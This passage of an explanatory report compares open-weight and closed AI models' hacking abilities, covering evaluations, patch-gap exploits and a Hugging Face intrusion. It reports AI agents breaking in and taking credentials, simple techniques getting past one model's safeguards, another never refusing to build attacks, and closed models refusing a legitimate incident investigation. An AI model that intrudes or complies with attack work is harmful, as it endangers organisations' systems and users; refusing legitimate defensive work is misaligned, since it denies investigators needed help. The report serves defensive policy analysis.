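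Small errors add up over many steps, as with the coding agents earlier, which may explain why the lag is longer on the network. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 32-step attack 72% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that gets 97% right. The lag also depends on when models are released. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so it finished at the level of the previous Opus model, which added nearly three months to its lag. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

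The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. The right-hand column below covers only tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

| Models compared | Cost of a full network run | Cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

These estimates use the developers' list prices from before DeepSeek's August increase, which would probably have more than doubled DeepSeek's estimated costs. The cheapest network run also achieved less, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of cyber capability. But on the narrow tasks it could do reliably, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5.

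CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber capability. Estimates for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, are less consistent. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so a single test of that skill probably overstates its overall cyber capability.

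AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the difference between AISI's four to seven months and Epoch's six to seven does not show that the lag has grown, but it does cast doubt on the idea that the lag is still shrinking. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had brought unusually large advances in April.

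### What a weaker model can do by trying again

On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through the same simulated attack, further than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading American models. The average doesn't show how often a model completed the whole attack, which matters to a defender. In AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did so in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

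If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times with Kimi K3 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as with a single attempt using the best closed model. Retries can therefore make up for a large capability gap when they cost little.

They don't help with a task the model cannot do at all. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The best American models gained full control on 20, though AISI and CAISI had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot switch off.

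Retries are also riskier on a real network than on the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A hospital that notices a failed break-in and closes the way in may prevent the next nine attempts, so a good alarm system could protect it more than a better model would. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody has given it initial access. Many small organisations have networks like that.

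### Time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. When a closed model first becomes good at finding flaws, its developer can give defenders access and block most misuse. Defenders then have time to repair the flaws it finds before a similar open-weight model appears.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments cannot keep a fixed capability away from criminals indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also compares AI with nuclear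 weapons, noting that nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner therefore recommends using the buffer to make society harder to attack. Some of that work requires the best AI, such as building new capabilities into widely used security software before attackers have them, but much of it can be done without, including training power grid operators and planning how to recover from a major attack. She also supports short delays before dangerous capabilities are released and better forecasts of when they will arrive, because both give defenders more time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm from a given spread of AI capability, as well as trying to limit the spread.

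Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and much better techniques for directing models and filtering out false reports, which a small organisation would have to learn or buy.

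The head start lasted a little under five months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, after a two-week delay while selected security partners tested the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that it too can build complex attacks from start to finish, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their tests. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But CAISI had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, never refused to develop working attacks when running as an agent, although it refused to answer most openly malicious questions.

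Preparation protects an organisation only if

time to find and repair the flaw + time to install the repair < preparation time

If finding and repairing a flaw takes two months, a five-month head start leaves three months to install the repair. That is plenty for a browser that updates itself within a week, but it may not be enough for a hospital scanner whose software changes only at its yearly service. In *a year to fix security*, jyn makes the same point about the whole industry, arguing that the best models can now find and repair flaws faster than people, so the hard part is getting the repairs onto machines.

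Some critics think the head start is too short to justify restricting access. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that powerful hacking capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious users and that organisations had to prepare. Mozilla's repairs suggest that even a few months can be very useful to an organisation that acts quickly. Toner concedes that the head start might be too short for other organisations, or that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

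Lambert doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic implied. In early October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software then came to light, and security workers called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stands by his view, but he says he is nervous about it and thinks "fine" may understate the expense and hard work ahead. It is hard to tell from one bad month how much harm open-weight models have done, partly because defenders using AI also uncover many flaws.

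### When a repair gives the flaw away

Fixing a flaw can help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Until the update reaches users, their browsers still have the flaw. Security specialists call this period the patch gap.

Turning a public security fix into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could do much of this work, building working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could do it too. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, so that visiting a web page could let an attacker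 read files on the visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

This result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 8 out of 18. GLM-5.3 could choose among the pending repairs for each version and needed only one of them to be useful, whereas Anthropic counted success or failure for each repair separately.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation, but Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. The total included preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in. A criminal group that had to do all this itself would find the first attack expensive and later ones cheap. About $100,000 spent on similar attacks against Chrome produced no successes, although a stronger open-weight model might do better. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, may be such a model, even though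 Moonshot had removed cyber material from its training.

Lambert points out that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

Even so, the experiment weakens the case that a lead of several months will protect defenders. Mozilla had used a closed model to search its code in the spring, and in the autumn an open-weight model could still break into its browser. GLM-5.3 could use the repairs to work out where to look, which is much easier than searching millions of lines of code. But the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which either Mozilla's earlier searches had missed or newer code had introduced. In the booking-program example, the weaker model found only flaws that the stronger one would also have found. In real searches,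 a weaker model may find flaws that a stronger one missed, so a defender has to keep searching.

Mozilla fixed the additional flaw on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but a week is still longer than the two days GLM-5.3 had. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and delivering them faster. These measures don't require a better model, and they protect users who have no AI of their own, as long as they let the browser update.

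### An older model in defence

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security warnings, and then had to work out what the agents had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a record of more than 17,000 events.

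Hugging Face's staff first gave the record to leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused a large part of the work because the record was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the record within the company.

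GLM-5.2, an open-weight model months behind the frontier, was good enough to reconstruct what a more capable attacker had done. The capability needed to read a record and put events in order does not rise with the attacker's skill in quite the way that the capability needed to find new flaws does. The best closed models were probably better at the job, but Hugging Face could not use them while they refused to do it. GLM-5.2 did not prevent the break-in, though. Hugging Face began using it after the agents had spent a weekend moving through internal systems and had taken several credentials.

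Other tests also suggest that GLM-5.2 is useful for security work. Two security companies found it as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools without depending on a few closed-model companies.

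Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. That is much easier for a company full of AI engineers than for a hospital. One reader of its disclosure asked whether an organisation with little hardware could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Nobody in the discussion could answer, but another reader said that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. Four of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktops do have enough memory to hold it at 4 bits. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that whoever runs the model must also control access, keep records, monitor it and test it for weaknesses.

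Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

They may both be right, about different systems. Defenders can fix a browser once and protect hundreds of millions of people. A hospital's network, however, has its own mix of old machines, medical devices and local settings, and someone has to check that each change will not interrupt care. If the hospital takes three months to make a change, a model that recommends it in an hour instead of a week hardly shortens the wait.

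### Which small actors gain

People and small organisations that use well-maintained software and let it update benefit most clearly. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla delivered repairs to hundreds of millions of users. A user with the repaired browser is safer than before, whatever model an attacker has, because those flaws are gone. This benefit came from somebody else's access to a leading model, so small actors got it without having to catch up.

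The two-person software firm can benefit from using a cheap model itself. GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task on tasks it could reliably do, so a hundred checks of the booking program would cost about $600. The firm can fix what it finds the same afternoon and install the fix on its own servers, so its customers face no patch gap. Its safety still depends partly on how its model compares with others, mainly those criminals use rather than those at the frontier. If criminals switch to a better open-weight model, the firm can download it the same day.

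Criminals, who are often small actors themselves, also gain. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that a model they can run privately could help with many parts of their work, and that one person could direct several hacking agents. This gain in absolute capability is largest against victims who have not installed old security patches, and a better closed model elsewhere does not protect them.

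The regional hospital may therefore end up worse off even though its AI improves. A downloaded model can help staff understand an attack, but it can't replace a scanner that no longer gets updates. Until the hospital can make changes faster, it would probably gain more from separating old machines from the rest of the network, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and paying an outside team to watch for break-ins.

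Whether a small state can keep up depends on its opponent. Ministries that install patches promptly and use open-weight models to search their own software for flaws can keep up with most criminals. A great power may have models that nobody else can use, and may have used them to find flaws that the small state's models cannot. Against that opponent, relative capability does matter, and the small state's best hope is early access to a closed model through its developer or an ally.
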